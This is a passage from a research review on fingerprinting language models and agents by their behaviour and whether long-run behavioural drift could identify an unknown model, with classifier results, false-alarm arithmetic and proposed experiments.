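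When the researchers added a component to the scaffold, such as a step for written reasoning, the model moved on the map. They predicted the movement from adding two components by summing the movements from adding each one alone. On a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers, the predicted and actual movements had a median cosine similarity of 0.90 across 12 models. On simulated household tasks, the median was only 0.63. The method also requires the probability a model assigns to a chosen text, which isn't available for most closed models.

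### Version, family or teacher

Drift researchers need to know whether a fingerprint identifies a single version or a whole family. Lugoloobi and colleagues report family-level scores of 75 to 81 per cent, slightly higher than their scores for single models. But six of their ten "families" contained one model each, and they counted Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as separate families. In the other four, some improvement is automatic because mistaking one model for another in the same family no longer counts as an error.

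The size of the improvement is some evidence of how closely the models in a family resemble each other. On one of the Wikipedia tasks, the classifier scored 80 and 81 per cent on the two Qwen3-VL models separately and 95 per cent on them as a family, so most of its errors on them must have come from confusing one with the other. It scored 97 and 65 per cent on the two Qwen3.5 models separately and 77 per cent on them as a family, which suggests that they shared few features it could use. A stricter test would leave one version out of training and check whether the classifier assigns it to the right family.

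Other evidence gives family an even smaller role. The two agents that Oderinwale found easiest to confuse ran on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which come from rival companies but belong to the same period. Oderinwale also measured how far apart agents were in their mix of actions, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here p and q are the shares of each kind of action for the two agents, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a mix of actions is. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no kind of action.

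| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

A Qwen model trained on Claude 3.7's records of fixing bugs behaved more like Claude 3.7 than any other two agents behaved like each other, with about half the divergence of other pairs. Generations of one family therefore seem to have been no more alike than unrelated models. This fits the prediction that imitation can matter more than model family. However, there was only one model trained this way, and its training covered exactly the kind of work in the test.

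Fujikawa and colleagues ran the 100 models on household tasks and measured how much their sequences of actions differed. A model's five nearest neighbours on the map were closer to it in behaviour than the remaining models were, by 0.88 standard deviations. The figure was 0.62 for neighbours chosen by family and 0.60 for map neighbours drawn only from other families. So a typical model had neighbours from other developers that acted about as much like it as models from its own family did.

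Similar ability explains part of this resemblance. After the researchers accounted for success rates and model size, the figure for map neighbours from other families fell to 0.31. In the three other environments, the adjusted effect was weak and sometimes disappeared.

Some fingerprints might also reflect a model's ability. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue against this because the correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and how easily they could identify it was only 0.14. But that correlation doesn't show whether the classifier uses ability as a clue, because very weak and very strong models could both be easy to recognise by their ability. The browser model UI-TARS answered only 3 per cent of questions correctly and was among the easiest to identify, perhaps because its failures were distinctive.

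### When the model isn't on the list

Wang and colleagues tested open-set identification by training a classifier on 16 models and testing it with four more that it had not seen in training. These four came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, each of which also had two models among the 16. The classifier correctly rejected 85 to 88 per cent of samples from the unseen models, so it usually did not mistake a new version for another model in the same family. This helps auditors detect a swapped model but makes it harder to fingerprint a whole family.

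The classifier also raised many false alarms. It accepted only 71 to 76 per cent of samples from listed models under the right name. If 50 of 1,000 suppliers had swapped in an unlisted model, an auditor testing one sample from each supplier would flag about 43 of the 50, but also about 255 of the 950 honest suppliers. Only about one flag in seven would be correct. To reduce false alarms, the auditor would need several samples from each supplier or a threshold that misses more swaps.

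A classifier can fail to recognise that a model is new to it, even if it would easily identify that model after training on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how well their classifier separated its sessions from those of known models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored up to 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, usually the easiest to identify when included in training, scored 0.38 on one shopping task, which is below chance. The classifier tended to rate its sessions as closer to the known models than those models' own sessions. A supplier that deliberately disguises its model can make any of these methods less reliable.

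### From a fingerprint to a drift signature

All four studies used short tasks. A drift signature would be a pattern of change in behaviour over a run that identifies the model, such as a steady rise in flattery or a fall in the number of new topics. No study published by early December 2026 seems to have identified an unknown model from such a pattern alone.

A few studies come close to identifying a model from how its behaviour changes over time. One of the 41 features in Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser study measures whether an agent slows down, by comparing its average pause in the first and second halves of a session. But they did not report how well this feature works by itself, and a longer context can slow any model. The repairs in AgentTrace are ordered in time, but they span only a few attempts at one task. Ko and Geiping ran debates between copies of the same model. These debates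 diverged by model as they went on, but Ko and Geiping did not try to identify an unknown model from its path. Kong and colleagues identified models late in very long conversations, but they used samples of the text rather than how it had changed.

A drift signature would not need to be perfect to be useful, because evidence from several runs adds up. Suppose that there are four equally likely candidates, and that a certain pattern of drift appears in 90 per cent of model A's runs and 20 per cent of each other model's runs. After n runs that all show the pattern, the probability that the model is A is

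0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 3 × 0.2ⁿ)

This gives a probability of 0.60 that the model is A after one run that shows the pattern, 0.87 after two and 0.97 after three. If the first run shows the pattern but the second does not, the probability falls to 0.16, because A rarely fails to show it.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so three agents in one town can't be counted as three runs. If they just copy one another, the probability of A stays near 0.60. The calculation also assumes that the list of models is complete. If an unlisted fifth model was as likely as the others at the start and shows the pattern as often as A does, the true probability of A after three runs is only 0.49, but the formula still gives 0.97. A newly released model from A's family could easily fit this description.

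The rates of 90 and 20 per cent would also have to come from experiments. If A showed the pattern in nine of ten test runs, its true rate could be from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

### What drift could add

An observer could look for a drift signature in ordinary logs, without special probes, even if the run ended before anyone asked which model was behind it. The browser fingerprint has the same advantage, but coding probes and malformed strings require access to the agent while it is running.

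Measuring change could also remove the effects of an agent's role or prompt. Let r be the effect of the role on some behaviour, d the model's drift, and e₁ and e₂ the random noise early and late in the run:

early = r + e₁

late = r + d + e₂

late − early = d + e₂ − e₁

Subtracting an agent's early count from its late count removes the effect of its role. Suppose that roles raise or lower an agent's daily quarrels by up to ten, while model A drifts up by two and model B down by two. An observer can learn little about the model from the late count alone, because the roles hide such a small difference. The observer could identify the model from the change if the noise is small, although subtracting one noisy measurement from another doubles the variance of the noise.

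If every agent starts at the same level, measuring the change in its behaviour identifies the model no better than measuring its late behaviour alone. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models started with nearly the same level of flattery, so a late sample would have distinguished them about as well as the change, though an early sample could not have. A role also probably affects the drift as well as the level. Copies of Qwen changed in different directions in two budget discussions, so the scenario affected their drift.

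### Why drift makes a poor fingerprint so far

The most direct evidence on whether drift could tell many models apart is discouraging. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took a real coding session of 1,242 turns and copied its context at 12 points. They gave each copy to 23 models and asked questions unrelated to the work, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat might answer "Python" after hours of coding. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant, and the drift was

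gap = average score after meaningless filler − average score after the real session

The filler had the same length and structure as the session, so the gap excludes the effect of length alone. Averaged over the 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 across the 23 models and was at least 0.30 for 17 of them, so most models drifted in the same direction and differed mainly in how far. Neither family nor the amount of reasoning predicted the gap well.

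The gap often appeared by the first point measured and then stayed, so watching for longer would have added little. Giving a model parts of the session in shuffled order, or an entirely different session, had a similar effect. Nearly all the models measured returned to the assistant's manner after one short exchange that reminded them of their role and showed the expected kind of answer. An ordinary remark from a user might therefore erase a signature that took hours to form.

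This test is incomplete because all 23 models read the same history, which they had not written themselves. Using a shared history makes the comparison fairer but removes any feedback from a model's own behaviour. Models that differ little after reading it might still diverge over a long run of their own.

An agent's history can also make one model act more like another. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model took over sessions that another had begun. On a web-shopping task, a large Qwen model did about 50 points better than a small one when each had its own history. The small model gained about 35 points when it inherited the large one's history. The shift was smaller but remained when the researchers compared only cases where both models had done equally well in the earlier sessions. Anyone trying to identify the small model from its trend would have seen a sudden improvement that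 came from the large model's history.

Fingerprints taken from individual replies seem more reliable when one model continues a conversation that another began. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) also studied such conversations. With four reference replies for each turn, its best methods detected the substitute in 89 to 95 per cent of cases after four turns, while raising false alarms in 2 to 7 per cent of sessions without a substitute. The methods differ in what they count as a substitute. One that compares exact probabilities rejected every session in which only the model's temperature had changed.

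The other agents in a town create a similar problem. In the mixed debates described earlier, models took on some of their partners' habits, including flattery, so a signature learned from copies of one model talking to each other might fail in a town that mixes models. An observer who doesn't know which model one agent runs on may not know what its neighbours run on either.

Identifying a model from its long-term drift also takes much longer than identifying it from a short test. The browser classifier had nearly reached its full accuracy after 100 events, and Zhao and colleagues reached 93 per cent with ten probes. The Gemini radio station took about seven weeks to settle into its template. Establishing how often a pattern like that recurs would take many such runs, and by then the developer might have released a new version. Short fingerprints become outdated too, but they are quick to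 renew. Once the sessions are collected, Lugoloobi and colleagues can retrain their classifier on all 14 models in about three seconds.

For now, fingerprints probably help research on drift more than drift helps to identify models. Researchers could copy an agent's context at the start and end of a long run, as Ding and colleagues did, and run a short identity test on the copies. This would not disturb the run, and it might reveal a change of model that would otherwise look like drift. The test's references would have to come from equally long contexts, or researchers might mistake drift for a change of model.

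Researchers could test whether drift signatures identify models by training three classifiers on the same runs, one using only early behaviour, one using only late behaviour, and one using only the difference between the two. They would then test all three on new runs, including runs with a different scaffold and runs of model versions missing from the training data. Kong and colleagues' long conversations, with three runs for each of five models, would be enough for a first attempt at the simplest part of this test, but not for testing whole families.
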